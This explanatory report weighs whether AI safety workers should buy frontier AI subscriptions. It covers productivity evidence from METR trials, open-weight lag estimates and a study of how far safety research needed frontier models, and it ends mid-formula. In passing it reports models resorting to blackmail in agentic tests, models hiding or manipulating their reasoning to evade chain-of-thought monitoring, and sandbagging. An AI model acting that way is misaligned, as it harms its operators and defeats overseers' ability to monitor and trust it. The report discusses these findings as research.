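# Research productivity and firsthand familiarity as reasons for AI safety workers to use frontier AI

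## What is being claimed and how to weigh it

Some people who work on reducing the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) buy products from the companies they think create those risks. They say that the products make their work more productive, and that people who never use them cannot judge what AI can do. People have argued over this defence since 2023, when OpenAI began selling ChatGPT subscriptions for 20 dollars a month. The most expensive plans now cost many times that.

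Suppose an alignment researcher, who studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, thinks that OpenAI's work could end in a catastrophe but pays the company 200 dollars a month for ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* lists plans at 100, 200 and 500 dollars. She uses the model to write code for her experiments and to answer questions about papers, and she wants to see for herself how good it has become. When a colleague objects, she answers that safety research needs the best models. Real people hold similar positions. In *How Much Does It Cost to Offset an LLM Subscription?*, Dickens (2025) argued that buying a subscription to a large language model (LLM, the kind of system behind ChatGPT) brings a dangerous superintelligence slightly closer, but reported that he subscribes to Claude, from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic.

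In this report, a safety worker is anyone whose job or campaign is to reduce risks from advanced AI. This includes the researcher, evaluators who test models, policy staff, advocates and organisers. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date, and labs are companies that develop frontier models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The researcher can use a frontier model through a chat subscription or through an API, the interface through which programs use a model, for which the lab usually charges by the amount of text processed. Either way, she may run it as an agent, a model that carries out a task of many steps with tools such as a code editor or a browser. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, which are the numbers that determine its behaviour, and run the model without paying the developer.

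### Three uses behind one defence

The claim that safety research needs the best models can refer to three uses of a model, and a good reason for one may not apply to another.

Sometimes a researcher studies the frontier model itself, for example to learn whether the newest model behaves differently when it appears to be under test. The strong claim is that she cannot get the result without a frontier model, because weaker models do not show the behaviour. The weak claim is that she could get a result from a smaller model but would have less reason to believe it holds at the frontier. Work of this kind usually needs thousands of recorded answers, which she would ordinarily collect through the paid API. OpenAI forbids Pro subscribers to extract data automatically, so she would probably have to pay for these experiments separately from the 200-dollar chat plan. They therefore give little support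 for buying that plan, even if they are indispensable.

Safety workers can also use the model as a tool for work on any subject, to draft, program, search the literature and criticise plans. The strong claim is that they could not do a project without it. People did alignment research before language models could write usable code, so anyone making this claim has to name a particular project, such as one that requires reading far more text than a small team could. Safety workers usually make the weaker claim that the model helps them do the same work faster or somewhat better.

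Finally, the model can be a source of knowledge about AI. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which directs people towards work on AI catastrophe among other problems, came close to the strong form of this claim in *To understand AI, you should use it. Here's how to get started* (2025). It told readers that they need to use the latest services regularly "to truly understand what AI can do". The weak form is that use adds something to what a person can learn from published tests, demonstrations and other people's accounts. This third use matters mostly to policy staff, advocates and organisers, who may never run an experiment but speak in public about what AI can do.

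The familiarity claim also justifies a smaller purchase than people tend to make because of it. 80,000 Hours advised readers to buy a paid plan for at least one month, and to spend at least five hours actively using it and five more learning and experimenting. A safety worker could follow that advice, cancel, and subscribe for another month when a markedly better model appears. 80,000 Hours predicted that readers who subscribed would probably keep their subscriptions, but because they would find them useful, with examples ranging from software to tenancy disputes and planning a day out on a road trip. Someone who subscribes to learn about AI and stays because the model is useful is relying on a different justification, which needs its own argument. They may also use the same subscription for both necessary work and idle use.

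Pricing makes the uses harder to separate. According to Anthropic's *What is the Max plan?*, 100 dollars a month pays for more chat, Claude Code (an agent for programming) and a monthly allowance of API credits, listed as 100 dollars in Anthropic's table of plans. A researcher on that plan makes one payment to study the model, work with it and get to know it. She can truthfully say that the subscription is essential to her experiments, even if they are only a small part of what she does with it.

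### Extra gain over the next-best substitute

The dispute took its present shape in the spring and summer of 2024, after several safety researchers had left OpenAI. On 20 May, adekcz (2024) wrote in *Cancelling GPT subscription* that he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave well when it mattered, and urged others on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many safety workers write, to cancel too. A few weeks later, *Boycott OpenAI*, a post on the related forum LessWrong, announced its author's own cancellation. The first reply to that post is an early and blunt statement of the productivity defence. The commenter argued that an individual boycott harms the user much more than it harms the company's revenue and reputation, and concluded: "Use the most powerful AI tools." He added that he held this belief strongly but had not justified it there.

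Another participant in *Boycott OpenAI* replied with a different comparison, between OpenAI's model and the next best model from a company he considered more ethical. When Anthropic's Claude Opus began to score about as well on most benchmarks, he judged the loss small enough and switched. He accepted that the tools are valuable and disputed only how much of that value depends on paying OpenAI.

The second comparison is the right one. What the worker would use without the frontier model is the next-best substitute: an open-weight, older or free model, or no AI. The extra gain is

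*value of the work done with the frontier model − value of the work done with the next-best substitute.*

Suppose that in six months the researcher would complete five experiments with the $200-a-month plan, four with a free or open-weight model, and two with no AI. The plan adds one experiment, not three, because without it she would use the free model. She has to weigh that one experiment against the $1,200 she pays OpenAI. If she runs her most promising experiments first, the fifth is also likely to be the least important.

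If a safety worker cannot do a project without a frontier model, the extra gain from using one is the value of that project minus the value of the best project she could do with a substitute, perhaps an experiment on an open-weight model or a piece of theory. A strong claim like this can therefore be true while the extra gain is modest. A weaker claim, that a frontier model slightly improves her work, can also imply a large extra gain if the work is very important.

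The next-best substitute depends on the purchase, but it is often a cheaper plan from the same lab. According to OpenAI, its 200-dollar plan differs from its 100-dollar plan in having a larger allowance and a faster mode for one model in Codex, the company's programming agent. Needing OpenAI's strongest models therefore does not justify the extra 100 dollars; a researcher would have to show that she runs out of allowance on the cheaper plan. With Claude, the larger difference is between the free plan and Pro, the cheapest individual paid plan. The free plan includes Anthropic's Sonnet and Haiku models, but not Opus, Fable or Claude Code. Pro includes Opus and Claude Code, and makes Fable available for additional usage credits. A researcher who programs all day would lose her programming agent if she switched to the free plan, whereas a policy analyst who asks a few questions a week might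 hardly notice the change.

These gaps change, so a judgment about whether a subscription is worth having can need revisiting within a year. In mid-2024 a commenter on *Boycott OpenAI* thought the free version of ChatGPT was so good that he would gain little from a subscription, though he had little idea how long this would remain true. By April 2025, 80,000 Hours reported that free users had limited access to GPT-4o, then OpenAI's best model for everyday use, and no access to its most powerful reasoning models or its Deep Research agent.

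A worker can also keep using the same model but change how they pay for it. Someone in the *Boycott OpenAI* discussion recommended the API, because typical chat use costs far less there than a subscription. Another reader liked the idea but kept the subscription for features that only the web application had, such as uploading documents and running code. Watts suggested in *Jacob Watts's Quick takes* that a safety organisation could host an open-weight model and charge users the 15 to 25 dollars a month that they now pay to a lab. Nobody in that exchange worked out whether such a service would cover its costs. If it did, a worker who needs only a competent assistant would have a substitute whose fee supports safety work.

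Substitutes can do harm too. Several people in the 2024 discussions left OpenAI for Claude, so their money went to a different lab. *Boycott OpenAI* accepts this on the grounds that Anthropic is a good deal more ethical, but calls the evidence too weak to say more. Dickens, who pays Anthropic, suspects that speeding up Anthropic is also bad, though he is not confident. The worker should weigh the extra gain from the frontier model against how much more harm paying for it would do than using the substitute.

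### Revenue and legitimacy

The more obvious harm is that a subscription adds to a lab's revenue, and labs spend money on building stronger models. Dickens estimated the effect through investors. A dollar of revenue raises a company's valuation by about $7 on his middle estimate, and companies tend to raise new capital equal to 5 to 20 percent of their valuation, which they then spend. On these figures, a dollar of revenue leads to $0.35 to $1.40 of additional spending, and the researcher's $2,400 a year leads to $840 to $3,360. Dickens expected the frontier companies to spend $66 billion in 2026, so her share would be at most about one part in twenty million.

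Whether so small a share matters depends on how large the total harm is. One way to express a subscriber's share is as the donation to safety organisations that would offset it. For a 20-dollar monthly subscription, the defender in *Boycott OpenAI* guessed less than 1 dollar a month, and a commenter who answered Watts guessed 10 dollars a year. Dickens estimated an average of 87 cents per dollar of subscription, or about 17 dollars a month. His median was only 6 cents, or 1.20 dollars a month, which is close to the two guesses. The average is much higher because his model leaves some probability that the harm is very large. None of these figures is based on measurement. Dickens said the total cost of offsetting the labs' harm was his hardest input to estimate, and he assumed that 10 to 100 times the present spending on AI safety would be enough.

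The other downside is that a purchase adds to the lab's legitimacy with investors, the public and people who worry about AI. In the LessWrong discussion *What would stop you from paying for an LLM?* one participant guessed that OpenAI gained more from being able to show growth and "willingness to pay" than from the money collected. Another had reasoned that 20 dollars a month was probably fine because people who shared his views, and were smarter and better informed than he was, did not think OpenAI was a horrible place. He stopped paying when some of those people left the company. He had relied on where safety researchers worked, but a newcomer might draw the same conclusion from what a well-known safety researcher buys.

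Subscribing lends a lab legitimacy only if other people know about it. If the researcher tells nobody about her subscription, the lab gains little beyond one more subscriber in its totals. If she publicly calls for a halt to frontier development, subscribing may weaken her credibility and strengthen the lab's. Supporters of a boycott often give this effect on credibility more weight than revenue. *Boycott OpenAI* expresses doubt that cancelled subscriptions would have much influence on OpenAI, and aims to discourage capable researchers from taking jobs there. A commenter who wanted a coordinated boycott of about a month thought it would matter far more as a signal than for the revenue withheld.

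Research credits, which are free or subsidised API use that a lab grants to researchers, reduce or remove the payment and leave the lab to cover the expense of running the model. They may also do more harm to the researcher's legitimacy, since she now has a tie to the lab that she ought to disclose. *Bregman makes a decent case for boycotting Chat GPT*, a 2026 forum post in favour of a boycott, discloses that its author's organisation, OneDay Health, received free API credits and still uses OpenAI's model in a tool for clinical decisions. A lab may still gain from use it doesn't charge for. When a participant in *Boycott OpenAI* mentioned rumours that OpenAI sometimes lost money on the requests it served, another replied that OpenAI would not serve them unless it benefited overall. He was talking about ordinary customers, but the reasoning applies at least as well to credits, which a lab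 gives away on purpose.

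## Does alignment research need the strongest models to study?

Labs that warn about the dangers of AI justify building it partly by arguing that safety research needs frontier models. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives this as a major reason the company exists. Anthropic accepted that researchers who prefer experiments to theory could in principle learn enough from small models, but doubted that they could in practice, because large models differ in kind from small ones and can change suddenly and unpredictably as they grow.

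Anthropic also argued that many of the most serious problems might arise only in systems near human level, for example if a model becomes able to deceive the people who train it. It said that some safety methods work only on large models, such as Constitutional AI, in which a model helps to train itself by judging answers against a written list of principles, and debate, in which models argue opposing sides so that a person can judge a question too hard to settle alone. In its view, researchers also have to learn how methods and behaviour change with scale, because the models they worry about do not exist yet. Anthropic expected that if large models turn out to be very dangerous, only work on large models could produce convincing evidence of the danger.

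Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a shorter version of the argument in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, also from 2023. He called it a "false dichotomy" to talk about safety and capabilities separately, and wrote that OpenAI's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. He added that safety progress had to increase relative to capability progress. In a later statement, *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI said it aimed to find safety methods that become more effective as models become more capable.

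In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), gives two examples of safety work that grew out of general AI progress. One is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers and was key to the early AI assistants. The other is chain-of-thought monitoring, in which developers read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. This became possible only when labs built models that reason in writing. But Pachocki reports that OpenAI can rely on such monitoring less and less, because stronger models are better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing it down. He also writes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer.

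An outside researcher may not need to buy access to a frontier model even if all of Anthropic's reasons are sound. Anthropic trained its first Claude in the spring of 2022 and at first kept it for safety research instead of releasing it, so its own researchers had the access those reasons require before the company had customers for the model. For the outside researcher, the models already exist, and she has to ask whether a different one would work for her experiment. Debate may fail on weak models, but she can test it on any model that is strong enough, including an open-weight model that reaches the necessary level a year later. To learn how behaviour changes with scale, she needs models of many sizes. But evidence that a particular new model is dangerous has to come from that model.

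### What published safety research needed

In 2026 a contributor to an AI safety forum tried to measure how often published safety research had needed a frontier model. The contributor collected 521 papers and blog posts from 2019 to 2025 from three annual reviews of technical safety research. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol then scored each one for capability dependence, which is how much establishing its central result required a frontier model. The classifier received the text, the date, the models that the researchers had used and information about the strongest model of the time. It scored 477 contributions and left the other 44 unscored because there was too little evidence.

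The scale runs from 1 to 4, and contributions score 1 if they made progress without experiments on AI models. The author's example is a 2022 paper on reward hacking, where an AI system earns a high score on its objective without doing what its designers wanted. The paper consists of definitions, proofs and computed examples.

A score of 2 means that smaller, older or specialised models were enough. In 2024, researchers tested latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal states during training to make it resist failures its developers did not foresee. They used an image classifier, a language classifier and the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, an open-weight model far behind the frontier by then.

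A study scores 3 when more capable models materially strengthened the research but weaker ones also showed the central result. For example, a 2025 set of experiments tested whether models acting as agents inside a company would turn against it. The researchers included leading models such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, but the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 also resorted to blackmail in 79 percent of trials of the main scenario. Another open-weight model, Llama 4 Maverick, did so after a small change to the prompt.

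A contribution scores 4 only if its central result depended on a frontier model. The example is deliberative alignment, a 2024 method that teaches a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. OpenAI's researchers established it on o1, which was then at the frontier, and no weaker model in their paper showed the central result. The score is a judgment about what that paper tested, so it would stay at 4 even if someone later got the same result from a weaker reasoning model.

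The classifier gave a score of 1 to 59 contributions, 2 to 248, 3 to 157 and 4 to 13. The table combines scores of 1 and 2 and shows how the shares differ for the most cited work and for work that a lab took part in.

| Contributions | No frontier model needed (1–2) | Stronger models helped (3) | Frontier model needed (4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 477 scored | 64.4% | 32.9% | 2.7% |
| The 96 most cited | 44.8% | 47.9% | 7.3% |
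| At least one frontier lab involved | 47.3% | 46.6% | 6.1% |
| Other known organisations | 70.7% | 28.2% | 1.1% |

The most cited contributions, meaning the top quarter by citations per year since publication, support the labs' case more than the full set does. Seven of these 96 contributions (7.3 percent) depended on frontier models. Those seven are over half of the 13 frontier-dependent contributions, although the 96 make up only a fifth of everything scored. If citations track importance, the few results that needed frontier models were unusually important. But citations also follow reputation and publicity, and labs took part in at least nine of the 13. Among contributions with a known affiliation, labs took part in 36.3 percent overall and 52.0 percent of the highly cited ones. The data cannot separate the value of access to strong models from the attention that a lab's name attracts.

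Differences between subfields are larger. All 43 contributions on theory and agent foundations, which studies idealised agents mathematically, scored 1 or 2. So did 86.5 percent of the 104 on interpretability, which tries to work out what happens inside a model. In evaluations and benchmarks, where researchers measure what models do, 62.5 percent scored 3. Control and monitoring had the highest frontier-dependent share, at 8.9 percent. Researchers in that subfield design safeguards meant to hold even if a model tries to get round them, so a model too weak to get round any safeguard is a poor test. Whether alignment researchers need the strongest models therefore depends on the kind of research they do.

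### What the scores leave out

A contribution can score 2 or 3 and still have relied on paid access to a lab's models. In the blackmail experiments, the models that counted as below the frontier included GPT-4o and Claude Opus 3, which are older but closed, so researchers outside the labs can use them only through their developers' services. Among 330 contributions in the study with comparable access data, 64.2 percent used both open and closed models, 25.8 percent used only open-weight models, 8.2 percent used only closed models through an API, and 1.8 percent used only a lab's internal models. About three quarters therefore used at least one closed model, although very few needed a frontier model. Among the highly cited contributions, 72.0 percent used both kinds, 12.9 percent used only open-weight models, and 11.8 percent used only closed APIs, which is only slightly higher than the overall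 share.

The author concluded that breadth of access is a better marker of influential work than access to frontier models. That fits Anthropic's point about scale, since a researcher who tests a dozen models from several developers can show whether a behaviour is general. Another possible explanation is that well-funded groups can afford more models and get more citations for other reasons. Either way, the finding gives researchers who use only open-weight models some reason to add a few closed ones, which need not be the newest.

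"Frontier" in this study also means the frontier at the time. Of the contributions from 2019 to 2022, 88.0 percent scored 1 or 2. The figure fell to 61.3 percent in 2023 and has stayed close to that since. The author suggests that capable chat models arrived around then and gave researchers something new to experiment on. A researcher in 2025 could study an ordinary chat model that no lab could have built five years earlier, and the classifier would correctly score her work as not needing the frontier. The study is therefore better evidence that researchers can do without the newest model than that safety research could have done without capability progress. A safety worker deciding whether to subscribe needs to know only whether researchers can do without the newest model.

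The reliability of the scores is uncertain. The author scored ten contributions by hand and agreed with the classifier on five. All five disagreements were between a 2 and a 3, and the classifier gave the higher score in four of them, so the true share of contributions that stronger models helped may be lower than 32.9 percent. None of the ten scored a 4, so no human checked the classifier's judgment on frontier dependence.

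In a second test, the classifier scored the same random sample of 100 contributions under three versions of its instructions. None received a 4 under the standard wording, but five did under wording more favourable to the labs' view. The number scoring 3 ranged from 30 to 40. Frontier dependence remains rare under every version, but the 2.7 percent figure is more precise than the method justifies.

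The larger problem is that the dataset cannot include work that labs never publish, which is the work most likely to need unreleased or very new models. It also omits projects outside the labs that never began because the people who wanted to do them had no access to a suitable model. If the projects that most needed frontier models are the ones nobody could carry out, a record of finished research understates how often such models are necessary. The size of this effect is unknown.

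The dataset also stops at the end of 2025, while Pachocki's account of chain-of-thought monitoring concerns OpenAI's Astra models, which reached customers in September 2026. Studying how monitoring fails when a model can do hard reasoning without writing it down requires a model with that ability, and such work might well score a 4. However, the share of frontier-dependent contributions fell from 6.5 percent in 2023 to 1.9 percent in 2025, while models improved greatly. With 13 such contributions in all, two or three papers could account for the drop.

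Finally, the scores describe only which models researchers needed as objects of study. A theory paper scores 1 even if its authors had a frontier model write all their code, so the study doesn't show how much models helped with programming or how much time they saved.

### How far open-weight models trail

A researcher who does not need the newest model could avoid paying a lab by using an open-weight model. Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one capability score, measured how far these models lag. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, or six months when Epoch required the open-weight model to have a strictly higher score than the earlier model. The gap in score was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5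 and GPT-5.5.

In Epoch's data, the open-weight Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6. GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship of August 2025, scored 150.0, and the original GPT-4 of March 2023 scored 126. Kimi K2.6's lead over GPT-5 is well within the margin of error, but its lead over GPT-4 is not. Researchers can now download models far stronger than any that existed when Anthropic and Altman set out their case. Capability alone is therefore no longer a reason to use a closed model for a method that needed a "large" model by the standards of 2023.

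The lag varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, includes an October 2026 estimate that open-weight models trail by 6 to 7 months in cyber capabilities, and a September estimate of about 7 months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), had found a somewhat smaller cyber gap. Two recent open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, whereas AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged one of the two, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, similar overall to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and similar in cyber capabilities to Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

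More recent estimates conflict. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days that open-weight models took to reach earlier frontier scores. On 3 December 2026 it put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a financial research benchmark. But Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives Kimi K3.1 Pro a score of 47 on a broad index, compared with 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, and suggests that the gap could grow to nine months. The estimates conflict partly because they use different units. When the frontier jumps, the gap in points widens at once, but the gap in days may still be small if closed models were at the open-weight level only recently.

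Open-weight models could be a worse substitute than these figures suggest. Epoch notes that they tend to do relatively badly on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively to public ones. An experiment on a new kind of behaviour is more like a private benchmark than a public one. The supply of open-weight models could also slow. Tom's Hardware attributes the possible widening of the gap to the frontier labs' defences against distillation (training one model on another's outputs) and to tighter American rules on renting chips to Chinese companies. Leading Chinese developers dispute how much they have relied on distillation. If they did rely on it, researchers who work on open-weight models have benefited indirectly from frontier models without paying for them.

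### What researchers can do with open weights

Open-weight models allow kinds of research that closed models rule out. A researcher can only exchange text with a closed model, but with an open-weight model she can also record the numbers that pass through the network, change them and watch the effect on its answers, retrain it, and compare copies from before and after. Latent adversarial training, for example, requires access to a model's internal states because it disturbs them. Pachocki hopes to combine chain-of-thought monitoring with monitors that read a network's internals, which researchers outside the labs can build only for models whose weights they have.

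Researchers may not be able to read even the written reasoning of a closed model. OpenAI designed o1-preview, its first public reasoning model, to hide its raw chain of thought from users. Pachocki says this was mainly so that nobody would be tempted to train the reasoning to look acceptable, and partly to prevent distillation. Anyone who runs an open-weight reasoning model, by contrast, can read everything it writes.

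For this kind of work, a closed frontier model adds almost nothing as an object of study, however capable it is. This makes the scores for interpretability harder to interpret. Outside researchers may have used small open-weight models because those were the only ones whose internals they could inspect, and their results might not hold for frontier models. An API subscription would not have helped them check.

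Open-weight models can also support research on dangerous capabilities. Epoch reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were already public, but users had not yet received the update. Epoch could warn about a current danger without a closed model, and the result is more alarming because anyone can download the model.

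Computing costs limit this substitution. The strongest open-weight models are too large for an ordinary computer, so researchers have to rent hardware or pay a hosting company, whose API usually gives no more access to the model's internals than a lab's does. Models small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card lag further behind the frontier than the strongest open-weight models do. In August 2025, Epoch found that these smaller models matched the frontier of up to a year earlier.

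Open-weight models cannot substitute for a particular closed model. CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 found that its safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of the American comparison models, and allowed help with developing cyber attacks. Equally capable models can behave quite differently because their developers trained them differently. An evaluator of a new Claude model therefore has to test Claude itself, and soon, since a regulator or customer deciding whether to rely on the model cannot wait six months for an open-weight equivalent. But a researcher developing a general method may lose little by waiting.

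### Experiments on models at today's level

Some people extend the argument for frontier models, holding that safety research on today's models is worth much less than research on the far stronger systems of the future. Another forum contributor mostly agrees but gives two reasons why models about as capable as today's could still matter when AI poses its greatest danger.

Developers may not be able to build models much stronger than today's and still be confident that those models are not scheming against them. If so, the strongest model they trust will have roughly today's abilities, and they will use it to monitor stronger ones. Researchers can practise that arrangement now.

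Researchers will also need trusted models as a baseline. To test a method for detecting hidden misalignment, they can train misaligned behaviour into one copy of a model and check whether the method distinguishes it from the original. The test is invalid if the original was already misaligned. Trusted models would also help detect sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. Researchers could plot how a skill grows with scale among trusted models, extend the curve, and become suspicious if a stronger model falls below it. The contributor expects the best trusted models to be much more capable than today's, but thinks it plausible that they will not be, especially if powerful AI arrives soon.

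The other reason is that computing power for experiments may become the bottleneck once AI systems do most of the work of planning and running them, because the shortage of human researchers will then matter less. Suppose an experiment takes a million forward passes (runs of the network over an input), and an AI researcher uses a thousand passes of its own to set it up. It could instead use 10,000 passes to find an equally informative version for a model that needs a hundredth of the computing power. The million passes of the smaller model would then use as much computing power as 10,000 of the larger one, and the total would fall from the equivalent of about 1,001,000 large-model passes to 20,000. In practice the smaller experiment would probably be less valuable, and the contributor is unsure how far researchers can shrink their experiments.

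If either reason holds, safety researchers have less need to move to each new model as it appears. Both reasons depend on a model reaching a certain level of ability, which open-weight models tend to do within months. But a researcher who works on small models still has to show that her results hold on larger ones, which is Anthropic's point about scale. She could develop a method on open-weight models, which she can inspect and retrain as often as she likes, and then run the finished version on several closed models through their APIs. She would pay the labs for one round of testing instead of the whole project.

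## How much AI tools speed up safety work

Safety workers who could study a weaker model may still want a frontier model as a tool for programming, searching the literature and drafting. Much of the careful evidence on that use comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. METR measures productivity partly to learn how much AI speeds up AI development. Participants in its studies have mostly been software developers, so the results apply best to safety researchers who program for much of the day but are a poor guide for advocates who mostly write letters and briefings.

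### METR's two randomized trials

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 16 programmers who contribute to large open-source projects. Each programmer listed real jobs, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then used a simulated coin flip to decide, job by job, whether the programmer could use AI. The programmers earned $150 an hour and worked on 246 jobs, which took two hours on average. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most chose Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were frontier models in the first half of 2025.

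Earlier field studies counted lines of code or submitted changes, which can rise even if nobody gets more done, because AI may write longer code and people may split their work into smaller pieces. Becker and colleagues avoided this problem by setting the list of jobs before each coin flip and measuring how long each job took.

The programmers in the study took 19 percent longer to finish tasks when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. Economists had predicted that tasks would take 39 percent less time, and machine-learning experts 38 percent less. The programmers had expected AI to save them 24 percent of their time. After the study, they still believed it had saved them 20 percent, which differs from the measured effect by about 40 percentage points.

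The slowdown is weak evidence about how today's tools affect safety work. The programmers had worked on their projects for five years on average, the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and reviewers held new contributions to high standards. Someone writing a new script for one experiment knows the code less well and has less of it to break. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five, many of them specific to that setting. They also warned that later models might well speed up the same programmers.

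These programmers' mistake about their own speed is harder to dismiss, because a researcher who says that her subscription makes her much faster is usually relying on the same kind of judgment. The programmers got it wrong even though they were experts at the work and had just spent weeks or months doing it with and without AI.

In August 2025 METR began a larger trial with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code. It recruited 57 developers, ten of them from the original group, and paid them $50 an hour to work on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that the returning developers took 18 percent less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. It estimated that the new recruits took 4 percent less, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. Both intervals include zero, so neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

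METR called these figures an unreliable signal, mainly because the people who liked AI most declined to take part. More developers than before refused to do half their work without AI, even for pay, and the cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse. Between 30 and 50 percent of the developers METR surveyed said they were not submitting some tasks. One avoided submitting work that would take him two hours with AI but 20 hours by hand, in case he was randomly assigned to do it without AI. Another never finished any task he had to do without AI. Developers who ran several agents at once also had trouble saying how long a task had taken, since they did other work while they waited.

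METR thinks the estimates are likely a lower bound, because the missing people and tasks were probably those with the most to gain from AI. Based on conversations with participants, it also thinks AI helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, though it calls its data very weak evidence for the size of the improvement.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside reanalysis, gives some idea of how much the missing tasks might matter. TFD estimated a speed-up of 6 percent across the whole sample, 12 percent on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 25 percent for the developer with the highest estimated gain. He then assumed that half the tasks and developers were missing and that the missing ones resembled the high end of the sample, which raised the overall estimate to about 20 percent.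 These assumptions favoured a large effect, but no adjustment of this kind can recover tasks unlike any in the data, such as a job that takes 2 hours with AI instead of 20.

### Surveys and transcripts

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 129 academics and PhD students. The median respondent reported finishing given tasks 3 times as fast with AI tools. The median reported gain in the value of their whole output was smaller, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on which of three questions METR asked. METR also asked one of these questions about other years, and respondents put their value gain at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and expected 2.5 times by March 2027.

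METR gives several reasons for discounting these answers. Only about 2 percent of the people it emailed replied, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more of the questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

METR's own employees, who count as safety workers here, reported the lowest value gains of any group. METR weakly favors the explanation that they know about the earlier trial and correct for the overestimation it found, though they might overcorrect. Evaluators may instead do different work from other respondents, or have fewer chances to switch to tasks where AI helps most. If so, other safety workers might also gain less than the median respondent.

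A researcher at METR tried to estimate the speed gain without relying on anyone's impression, using 5,305 records of Claude Code sessions by seven of METR's technical staff in January 2026. A language model read a summary of each session and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful parts by hand. The researcher compared this with the time the staff had spent, counting every ten-minute window in which they typed at least one message. The estimated speedup ranged from about 1.5 times for one person to about 13 times for another.

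The study treats these numbers as a soft upper bound on the real gain. In the 34 cases where humans also made an estimate, the language model's estimate was usually within a factor of two or three of theirs and tended to be too high. Staff also used Claude Code only for work they expected it to help with, including some they would otherwise have skipped. One staff member would not have done 3.5 of eight checked pieces of work without AI, and these made up about 47 percent of the hours that AI had supposedly saved him. The person with the 13-fold factor ran more than two main agents at once on average, which raises output but may add mostly lower-value work. Epoch AI gave the same warning about its estimates for Codex users, because engineers without AI would have built less or built something else.

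### Why speed overstates value

METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) gives the example of a software engineer who splits an eight-hour day equally between writing documents and changing a program. Without AI, each document and each change takes an hour, so she finishes four of each. AI then halves the time each change takes but doesn't speed up the documents. If she still spends four hours on each activity, she finishes four documents and eight changes.

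With AI, she could do her old day's work in six hours instead of eight, which is 8/6, or 1.33, times as fast. Her new day's work takes eight hours but would have taken 12 without AI, so she does it 12/8, or 1.5, times as fast. The value of her day's work grows by a factor between these two. If that value is the square root of documents times changes, it rises from √(4 × 4) = 4 to √(4 × 8) = 5.66, a factor of 1.41.

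These three figures are close together because AI made only a modest difference. If AI sped up program changes fivefold, a worker would do the old tasks 1.67 times as fast and the new ones 3 times as fast, while her output would be 2.24 times as valuable. A worker who asks how long today's work would have taken without AI is therefore likely to overstate the gain in the value of her output, and the error grows as the tools improve.

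METR calls the extreme case a "Cadillac task", meaning work that someone does only because AI has made it quick. Its survey report gives the example of a researcher who has AI build an interactive dashboard for her data, which might have taken her days by hand but hardly matters to the project. Other examples from METR's own offices include a chart of all the dependencies between tasks in a project, and a complete second version of a project's statistics to check one result. A safety researcher could truthfully say that AI did each of these 20 times as fast and still finish the month with about the same findings.

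Anthropic's economists estimated a productivity gain of roughly 17 percent for the economy. They based this on findings that people regularly used Claude for about 11 percent of work tasks, weighted by wages, and that it cut the time for a task by 80 percent. METR thinks the estimate is probably too high, because people use Claude for the parts of a job it does well. For example, an analyst might translate one paragraph with Claude in a fifth of the usual time, but the rest of her reading in foreign languages might not speed up as much.

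The order of the three measures depends on people choosing their tasks well and knowing how much AI speeds up each one. METR notes that the order could reverse if they don't, and its trial gives some reason to think they often don't. For example, someone who spends her afternoons on side projects because agents make them enjoyable could have a value gain smaller than her speed gain on her old tasks, or no value gain at all.

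### The bottleneck formula

Faster programming also leaves the rest of the job as slow as before. Let *p* be the share of a researcher's time that a kind of work took before she had AI, and let *s* be the factor by which AI speeds that work up. Something that used to take her an hour now takes (1 − *p*) hours for the parts AI does not affect, plus *p*/*s* hours for the parts it does. So

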